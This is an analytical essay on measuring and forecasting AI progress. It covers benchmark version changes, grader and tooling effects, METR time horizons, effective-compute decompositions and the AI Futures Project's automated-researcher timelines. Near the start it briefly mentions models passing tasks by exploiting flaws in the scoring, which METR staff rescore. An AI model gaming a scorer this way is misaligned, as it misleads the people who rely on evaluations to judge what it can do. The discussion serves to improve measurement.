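In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested o3 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* suggests that the scores differed because the December result came from a prerelease version of the model and because the number of problems in the benchmark had changed since then. A table of scores labeled only "o3" and "FrontierMath" would not show either difference.

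Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out everything that such a table should record:

Y = h_{b,v}(θ_{m,t}; p, r, j) + ε.

- Y is the score.
- θ_{m,t} is the ability of model m at date t. It may be several abilities rather than one number.
- h_{b,v} is the function that turns ability into a score on version v of benchmark b.
- p is the prompting and the tools around the model.
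- r is the computation the model may use to answer.
- j is the grader, which may be a program, a person or another model.
- ε is the remaining error.

A score is an ability as one version of one test measures it under particular conditions, plus error. Costa calls this an accounting identity and doesn't fit it to data, but it is a useful checklist for comparing scores from different years. The difference between two scores reflects a change in ability only if the benchmark, version, tools, computation and grader all stayed the same, or if someone has corrected for the changes.

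Changes in grading are easy to overlook. METR's staff look for runs in which a model passed a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore those runs. If the staff became stricter over the years, newer models would look worse than older ones of equal ability. Costa also cites research in which the same answers received different scores when a different language model graded them.

### How a series breaks

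SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software, suffered from saturation and leaked questions. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of its announcement. OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. So at least 16% of the benchmark's problems were faulty.

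Part of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from a hidden ceiling on scores. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models would have gone from solving 89.6% of the sound problems to 96.8%. That is a gain of 1.25 in log-odds, more than three times as large.

But OpenAI found that models that had seen faulty problems in training were more likely to pass them, because they knew details that the tests required and the instructions left out. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much the faulty tests flattened the trend and how much the leaks steepened it.

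OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later reported that the best score on the new test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.32 a month, compared with 0.06 a month in the last six months of the old test. A forecaster would notice the drop in level between the two tests, but might mistake the change in pace for an acceleration in AI progress. The best score on the new test was also by then about as high as the score at which OpenAI gave up on the old one.

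One way to prevent leaks is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI's *AI in math* announces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. No solution could have been in the training data of models released by then. Once someone publishes a solution, though, later models can learn it, so the benchmark can't fairly compare a 2026 model with a 2028 one. It can still record when AI first solves each problem.

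Correcting a benchmark's faulty questions also breaks its series of scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all four levels of difficulty. Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

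Correcting a benchmark can change the measured growth rate even if the ranking of models stays the same. Suppose errors make 20% of a benchmark's problems impossible to pass. A model that solves 10% of sound problems will score 8% on the old version, and one that solves 50% will score 40%, a gain of 32 points. On the corrected version, the scores will be 10% and 50%, a gain of 40 points. A forecaster who compares the first model's old score with the second model's new score will find a gain of 42 points, from 8% to 50%. Epoch AI published second-version scores for some earlier models, which lets forecasters avoid this error when comparing those models with newer ones.

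For changes in the tools around a model, the best-documented case is METR's. In January 2026 it moved from Vivaria, its own software for running AI agents, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran five models on the original tasks with both:

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
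| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times with Vivaria and 5.5 times with Inspect, a modest difference. The choice of software matters much more over a shorter period. From o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about five months later, the horizon doubled 0.4 times with Vivaria and 1.1 times with Inspect. Much of this difference is probably noise. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with one framework than with the other, and both did better with Vivaria. Three models tested on the enlarged set of tasks had nearly the same horizons with both frameworks.

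METR also chooses an agent setup for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. The options include developers' own coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. As these tools improve, horizons will rise even if the models stay the same. This is reasonable if the aim is to track what AI can do with the best tools available at the time, but it means that the rise in horizons isn't all due to better models.

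Human baselines change too. In version 1.1, METR revised its estimates of how long people take on 26 tasks. Because the horizon is expressed in human time, such a revision can lengthen or shorten it even if no model is rerun. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, horizons rose by 0.36 to 0.56 of a doubling. At 131 days per doubling, switching to that method partway through the series would look like an extra 47 to 73 days of progress.

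### Linking with common questions or common models

*Linking* means placing scores from two tests, or two versions of one test, on a common scale. One method is to include some of the same questions in both. Suppose two tests have 100 questions each and share 40 of them. Last year's model took only the first test, scoring 60% overall and getting 20 of the shared questions right. This year's model took only the second, scoring 55% overall and getting 28 of the shared questions right. The overall score fell because the new questions are harder, but the score on the shared questions rose from 50% to 70%, an increase of 0.85 in log-odds.

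This method fails if the shared questions leak, and they are the most likely to leak because they have been around longest. This year's model would then score higher on them than its ability warrants, and the link would overstate progress.

The other method is to run the same models on both versions and fit a line through their paired scores:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + ε.

Here g is the chosen scale, such as log-odds. Suppose three models have log-odds of −1, 0 and 1 on the old version and −2, −1 and 0 on the new one. The new version is harder by one unit for all of them, so α is −1 and β is 1. Because β is 1, growth rates are the same on both versions. If the new values are instead −2.2, −1 and 0.2, β is 1.2, and the same models appear to improve 20% faster on the new version.

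The answer can depend heavily on g. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.04 in probits and 1.31 in percentage points. The models therefore improved at about the same pace on both tests when measured in log-odds, but 31% faster on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, more answer options and heavier demands on reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same thing, and no choice of scale can fix that. Costa therefore presents the comparison as a stress test.

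### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, found that the public data could not support the intended analysis, and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. It records 144 dated events, counting each release, result, correction or change of method separately. Of the systems, 35 are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download them, and 27 are closed.

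A forecaster who wants to know how much training compute it takes to reach a given time horizon needs systems for which both are public. These counts follow from Costa's figures:

| Public data | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and METR horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Horizon only | 19 | 0 |

The forecaster has seven data points, none of them a closed system from 2026. The gaps depend on what developers choose to disclose, so they aren't random. Fitting a curve to these seven systems would give the forecaster little information about the newest systems, which matter most for a forecast.

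The gap for open-weight systems may be smaller than it appears in the table. Costa recorded horizons from version 1.1 of METR's tasks. According to its update log, METR also added horizons for several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. An audit that included the original version would probably find more than seven systems with both numbers, but it would need a link between the two versions.

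The audit also found that the evidence comes from few sources. Of the 71 events that report a substantive number, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as one with 1.85 equally represented sources. If METR's tasks or methods are biased, most of the record shares that bias, and there is too little overlapping data from other groups to estimate its size.

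But the 73% probably overstates METR's share. The audit includes 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, or 52 results, so it seems to count each system twice. METR calculates both horizons from the same runs and the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would lower the share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

Costa chose the 62 systems partly because they had the records that the planned forecast needed, so the percentages describe this sample, not AI evaluation in general. Costa also worked alone, and another author might have selected different systems or classified the events differently. The shortage of systems with recorded values for both compute and horizon is more convincing than the exact percentages, because developers of closed models would have to disclose much more to change it.

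### From one METR version to the next

To link the original METR tasks with version 1.1, Costa fitted a line to the base-2 logarithms of the horizons of seven models measured on both. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one model gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

With this slope, a doubling on the original version corresponds to 1.206 doublings on version 1.1. If the horizon doubles every seven months on the original version, it goes through 1.206 doublings in the same seven months on the new one, and each doubling takes

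7 / 1.206 = 5.8 months.

The interval for the slope corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 6.9 months. Over three years, the horizon would grow 35-fold on the original version and 74-fold on the new one, although the models and their abilities are the same.

However, the seven-month figure covers the years since 2019, and the link includes no model older than GPT-4. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on version 1.1, partly because that would have required major changes to the tools. When it combined the original horizons for those models with the new estimates for later ones, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. The link is more reliable for models released since 2023. Dividing METR's original doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found with the new tasks.

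Even the slope depends on when one collects the data. METR's January announcement gives horizons on both versions for seven models, apparently the same ones, and their slope is about 1.26. Costa used figures from August, after METR had corrected its fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons more than older models', which probably explains Costa's lower slope.

Linking two versions of a test doesn't show which one gives the right growth rate. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It kept 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged, removed 15, revised the rest and added 73 new ones. Horizons calculated from the 102 unchanged tasks alone would help show how much of the faster growth comes from the changes to the test.

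Seven models are too few for a precise link. Costa estimates that with seven, there is an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope only if the change is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 common models for METR's versions and 23 for the two MMLU tests, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. A 10% change would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 6.4 months, so a target ten doublings away would be reached about half a year earlier.

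Choosing models with widely spread scores can reduce the number needed. The uncertainty of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the scores and to the square root of the number of models, so doubling the spread reduces uncertainty as much as testing four times as many models.

### Designing a test that lasts

A test designer can start by numbering and dating every change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* does this even for small changes, such as an upgrade to the software that runs the models or a new rule that a run still counts if up to 2% of the questions fail to execute. Epoch AI also kept the old version online when it released the new one.

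The next version should be ready before the current one saturates, because models that all score near the ceiling can't show how the two scales relate. Costa recommends choosing the common models from across the old range of scores and from several developers. Some should be open-weight, because anyone who keeps a copy can run it on every future version. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, in part because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

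A benchmark designer who reuses some questions in every version should keep them private and add fresh questions of the same kind each year. If new models do much better on the old questions than on the fresh ones, while older models do equally well on both, the old questions have probably leaked.

Evaluators should test each new model twice, once with the same tools and computing allowance as earlier models and once with the best available. The first series of results tracks changes in the models themselves, and the second tracks what a user could get from AI that year. Evaluators who can run only one series should choose it based on what forecasters want to predict, and they shouldn't switch later without a period of overlap between the two.

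The designer should store every answer from the models and every attempt by the people who set the human baseline, including the failures. If an answer key turns out to be wrong, the designer can regrade the old answers, even those from models that no longer exist. If the method for estimating human times changes, the designer can recalculate the whole series without paying anyone to repeat the tasks.

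## Models that explain progress by its inputs

A well-kept series of scores shows how fast AI systems have improved, but it can't tell a forecaster what would happen if developers ran short of chips. A trend over time has the form

capability = a + r × year,

and the only thing a forecaster can change in it is the year. An input-based model replaces the year with the things developers use:

capability = f(compute, data, talent, money).

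Economists call this a *production function*. Dafoe proposed building one for AI, with the time spent and earlier achievements as further inputs. With such a function, a forecaster can work out how a chip shortage or a doubled budget would affect progress, but has to know f and forecast every input. A model that includes money alongside computing power and staff can count the same effort twice, because developers spend most of their money on those two inputs.

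The simplest of these models uses the trend in a single input. Dafoe says the forecaster must be able to extrapolate that input credibly, which may be impossible if the dynamics behind the trend change, and to map it to outcomes that matter.

Both conditions are hard to meet for revenue, which pays for the inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off, and nobody knows how much revenue would show that AI can do most jobs.

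Training compute has a better record than revenue on the first condition. The second is harder to meet, as figures from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, show. In December 2026 Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss (the log-perplexity that OpenAI publishes) with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. These are the results for four OpenAI models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

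| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, yet o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which leaves pretraining loss unchanged. A forecaster who predicted capability from pretraining alone would have expected almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3.

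### Effective compute

Developers also get more out of the same hardware by improving their algorithms. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the resulting gain in efficiency. If this year's algorithms need a third as much compute as last year's to reach the same capability, a training run of a given size now has three times the effective compute.

Suppose developers use four times as much training compute each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth three times as much. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. Now let the growth in compute fall to twofold:

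| | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | ×4 | ×3 | ×12 | ×1,728 |
| Slower compute | ×2 | ×3 | ×6 | ×216 |

After three years, developers have an eighth of the effective compute that the old trend implied. At the old pace they would have reached that level in about 2.2 years, so they are ten months behind. Someone who simply extended the trend over time would not have predicted this delay.

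The slower scenario may still be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If the shortage also cut algorithmic gains to twofold a year, effective compute would grow only 64-fold in three years.

### Why the past doesn't reveal the split

Effective compute could grow twelvefold a year because compute grows sixfold and algorithms contribute a factor of two, or because compute doubles and algorithms contribute a factor of six. The record of effective compute would look the same either way. But if compute stopped growing, three more years of algorithmic progress at the same rate would bring an 8-fold gain in the first case and a 216-fold gain in the second.

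Knowing how much compute developers used doesn't settle the matter, because nobody observes effective compute directly. Researchers see capability, and have to work backwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the equation

C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute with the same algorithms, and b rises as algorithms improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need less compute for the same capability by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

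In that study, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Suppose their training compute grew fourfold a year over the same period. Each of these values of k then accounts for the whole gain:

| k | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Algorithmic efficiency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 | ×24 |
| 0.168 | 0.23 | 0.32 | ×6.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | ×3.9 |

The three rows fit the past equally well because compute grew and algorithms improved steadily over the same period. More years of the same growth wouldn't separate their effects. To do that, researchers need models that differ in compute but not in algorithms, or a period in which only one input grew.

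### Estimates of algorithmic progress

In some older fields, it is easy to measure how much of the improvement comes from hardware. Researchers can, for example, run an old chess program on a new computer. Katja Grace's 2013 review of six areas of computing, including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers, found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

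For language models, the standard estimate comes from Anson Ho and others in 2024. They used results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text, and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

The Rosetta Stone study, also led by Ho, estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models that differ in size but share algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the range across the three families was 1 (no progress) to 50. The study also tracked the models with the best algorithms, whether or not they were the most capable overall. This gave a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

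Much of the spread comes from one model family, LLaMA 3.1. Its k of 0.12 implies a gain of about 20-fold a year, compared with fourfold for LLaMA 2. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

Measuring algorithmic progress in equivalent compute makes the disagreement look worse than it is. When k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so it would take an enormous amount of compute to match even a modest algorithmic improvement. Measured directly in capability, the same estimates imply that algorithms alone add between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year. That range is still wide, but it reduces the uncertainty about what happens if compute stops growing from fiftyfold to fivefold.

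The estimates also differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Ho's 2024 study used text prediction, on which GPT-4o and o3 are almost identical. The Rosetta Stone paper used a capability index, which includes the gains from reinforcement learning, and attributed those gains to algorithms. As one would expect, its estimate is higher.

Relying on the wrong outcome can make a forecast badly wrong. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's explanation of why Cotra's biological anchors forecast predicted too late a date. Cotra was close on how much developers would spend and what compute would cost, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, based mainly on a study of image recognition. Alexander puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% a year to a factor of 243.

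### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations treat an algorithmic improvement as a fixed multiplier, worth the same in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and others, 2025) tested this assumption. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In experiments on small models, the main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute.

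*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a technique that uses only part of the network for each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. A developer limited to runs of 10^20 operations would miss most of that benefit.

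If this is right, multiplying the growth in compute by the growth in algorithms overstates progress, because part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from having more compute. The three-year figure of 216 in the earlier example would then be too high. The Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges this problem. It assumes that gains don't depend on scale because the researchers lacked the data to check.

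Scale matters most to people who expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without extra hardware. If past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, extrapolating from it would overstate how much such systems could improve with a fixed amount. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. In the invented example, a company that tested mixture of experts while training at 10^20 operations would have recorded a gain of 1.1. It would not count the later rise from 1.1 to 4 as progress from new algorithms, because that rise would come from compute.

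This is a good reply if companies do measure progress that way. Davidson is guessing that they do, and asks them to publish the data. Estimates that compare models many years apart, as Ho's did, still have the problem.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, so the historical relation between inputs and progress describes research done by humans. If AI systems take over part of the work, better AI leads to faster research, which leads to better AI. Forecasters then have to model a changing relation with little data from after the change began.

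How much this feedback matters depends partly on what else the research needs. Dafoe gives the example of a function that equals the smallest of its inputs. If progress requires equal amounts of labour and experiments, ten times as much labour achieves nothing until the company can run more experiments. If the pace of progress is instead proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast. AI would then have to multiply labour by 2.9 to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

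It also depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Let b be the ratio between the time one doubling of research speed takes and the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes six months, these are the next four, ignoring any limit on how intelligent a system can be:

| b | Length of each doubling, in months | Total for five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
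| 1.2 | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4, 12.4 | 45 months |

With b at 0.7, all later doublings together would take less than four more months. With b at 1.2, research still gets faster, but each further doubling takes longer. The first doubling takes the same time in every row, so a forecaster who has seen only that doubling can't tell which row applies.

Feedback is hard even to recognise when it happens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published log-perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. AI helping with the research would produce a bend like this, but so would a sudden increase in compute or a backlog of unused ideas.

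OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a similar explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. gw thinks METR should have discussed this explanation and calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

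Dafoe calls such a reserve an *overhang*. If gw is right, the slow years and the fast months are parts of the same process, and the average rate over both predicts future progress better than the latest rate. Log-perplexity fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, or roughly 0.043 a year. OpenAI expects new transformative capabilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70. A model would get from 0.76 to the middle of that range in about five months at the recent rate, or about 20 months at the average rate.

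OpenAI's account allows for feedback later, with AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and it considers a rapid series of advances in pretraining conceivable as early as 2027.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known attempt to include feedback in a forecast is the AI Futures Project's model. Two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute it would take to automate them. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted human-level AI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the prediction moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

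The AI Futures Project concentrates on two skills, coding and *research taste*, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. Next comes the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which also matches the best human researcher's taste, so that the company no longer needs human researchers. In simplified form, the simulation repeats a loop:

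1. The company's human staff and compute grow along projected paths.
2. AI adds coding labour and improves the choice of experiments, while compute limits how many experiments the company can run.
3. The resulting research makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
5. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and gives it better taste, which speeds up the next round.

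Some of the model's values are based on measurements. In the December 2025 version, the forecasters used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. To estimate how fast research taste improves, they used how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. They describe many of the remaining values as intuitive guesses, and visitors to the project's website can change them.

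The forecast depends heavily on these guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, wasn't sure whether an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years. The gap is about ten doublings, which would take three and a half years at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo also assumed that each doubling would take less effective compute than the last. He reasoned that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon. Replacing this assumption with a plain exponential moved the forecast date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

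The model's structure matters just as much. The group's previous model, from April 2025, gave January 2027 for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder when run with Eli Lifland's median settings. The new one gave December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so doubling research effort permanently doubled the growth rate, and a bug exaggerated how much early systems helped. Another year came from treating compute for experiments as an input, and the rest came from slower projected growth in compute and staff and from new parameter estimates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that improving the model changed the group's views more than new evidence did.

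The new model estimated much weaker feedback than its predecessor. In the old model, b was about 0.7. In the new one, when only research taste improved, the median b was 1.2, and doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

Lifland, who helped build the model, moved its median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for modeling mistakes and for data shortages, which the model doesn't represent separately.

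### Measuring the speed-up from AI directly

Over the next eight months the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added revenue and *coding uplift* to a method that had relied on time horizons alone. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated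 Coder in May 2028.

Using uplift avoids having to guess which time horizon matters, but nobody knows the current value well. METR had measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 and thought them too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the date changes like this:

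| Current uplift | Months to an uplift of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

Uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, which the paper describes as somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the same people hadn't chosen the uncertain values in all three.

### The November 2026 forecast

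Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast sharply in November, after METR's report on Anthropic led them to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

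The forecasts used several methods. One of the simplest extended the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, assuming no further speed-up from automation, and gave July or September 2027. An exponential fitted to the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027.

They also kept the old model and discarded every simulation without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because this ruled out some of the fastest growth.

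Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right and only its parameters were off. But a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt the model itself. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. In the median surviving simulation, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That seems hard to reconcile with METR's finding, from the same month as the forecast, that its staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

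The 1.7 is also uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The 1.7 assumes a total speed-up of 2, with AI accounting for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale. Applying the same 80% to METR's range puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4, and the low end is no higher than the figure the group used for May. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

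### Feedback, or a late start?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* questions whether the acceleration at Anthropic has much to do with feedback from AI agents. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, also about twofold. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its pace once. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

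This explanation fits the public record well, though nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse and noisy. It would undermine the filtered simulations, which assume that AI caused the 1.7. It affects the straight-line extrapolation less, since that needs only the recent pace to continue and still gives 2027. But a one-time gain from reinforcement learning would also make that pace less likely to continue, because developers can't keep raising reinforcement learning's share of their compute. In 2027, Anthropic's pace should keep rising if feedback is strong, but stay near its new level or fall back if the cause was a late start.

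Another criticism is that these forecasts follow benchmarks, while AI does much less in practice. Naam includes the AI Futures Project's forecasts in his criticism of the METR trend, because the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI have lengthened far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario implied. According to an exchange at Second Thoughts, when the project graded that scenario, overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, but uplift was only 17% of its predicted value. The overall figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The shortfall in uplift is a serious weakness because uplift drives the feedback.

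One of the forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but they could be paying for help with office work that does nothing for AI research. The November estimate is more direct evidence against the objection. If METR's figures are right, the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.

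Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group was right to move its dates forward, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and notes that with exponential growth, small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot.

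## Different measures for different purposes

The November forecasters wanted to predict when AI would take over AI research, so they needed to know how fast one company was improving its models. That figure would be little use to a business deciding whether to automate its call centre. Brundage argued in 2015 that the purpose of measuring has to be decided first, because it determines both what counts as the system (the *level* of analysis) and the conditions for judging it (the *unit* of analysis).

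Brundage lists several levels at which researchers can measure progress: a single AI system across many tasks, a collection of specialised systems that each do their own task, people and machines working together, and the ideas in the research literature. Progress can occur at one level without occurring at another. Ten new programs that each master one task are a big advance for the field, though no single system has become more versatile. A programmer with an AI assistant may get faster even if the assistant still fails just as often when working alone.

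The unit covers conditions such as hardware, training data and human help, which distinguish Brundage's "states of the art". A clinic with one ordinary computer needs to know what runs on that computer, while a government worried about a hostile state needs to know what runs on the largest cluster anyone owns.

Human help is the most awkward of these conditions to score. Brundage's example of progress through less tuning is DeepMind's DQN, which learned many Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or pointing out what mattered on the screen. The helper's skill also matters, because a system that a novice can set up is an advance over one that needs a graduate student. But more human involvement can also be progress if it lets the person and the machine do better together, so someone studying human-machine teams should score the same help differently.

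### Automating a customer-service job

Brundage asks whether AI could plausibly do a customer-service worker's job. The worker has to understand what customers say and perceive things such as the damage in a photograph. Suppose system A handles 95% of written complaints correctly but only 40% of photographs, and system B does the reverse. A list of the best result for each skill would show 95% for both. But on cases that need both skills, either system alone would get about 38% right, if its errors on the two are independent. Combining A and B perfectly would raise that to about 90%, and if a fifth of the otherwise successful cases went wrong in the handover, it would fall to 72%. An employer cares about the last figure, which can't be calculated from the two benchmark scores alone.

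Brundage therefore wanted models of progress to include the ease of integration, with a positive term where abilities support each other and a negative one where combining them reduces performance. Developers have largely solved the integration problem in this example, since a single model can now process both text and images. The point still applies to jobs that combine other abilities. Brundage cites the economist David Autor on workers who provide several services at once, such as a waiter who brings food and chats with customers.

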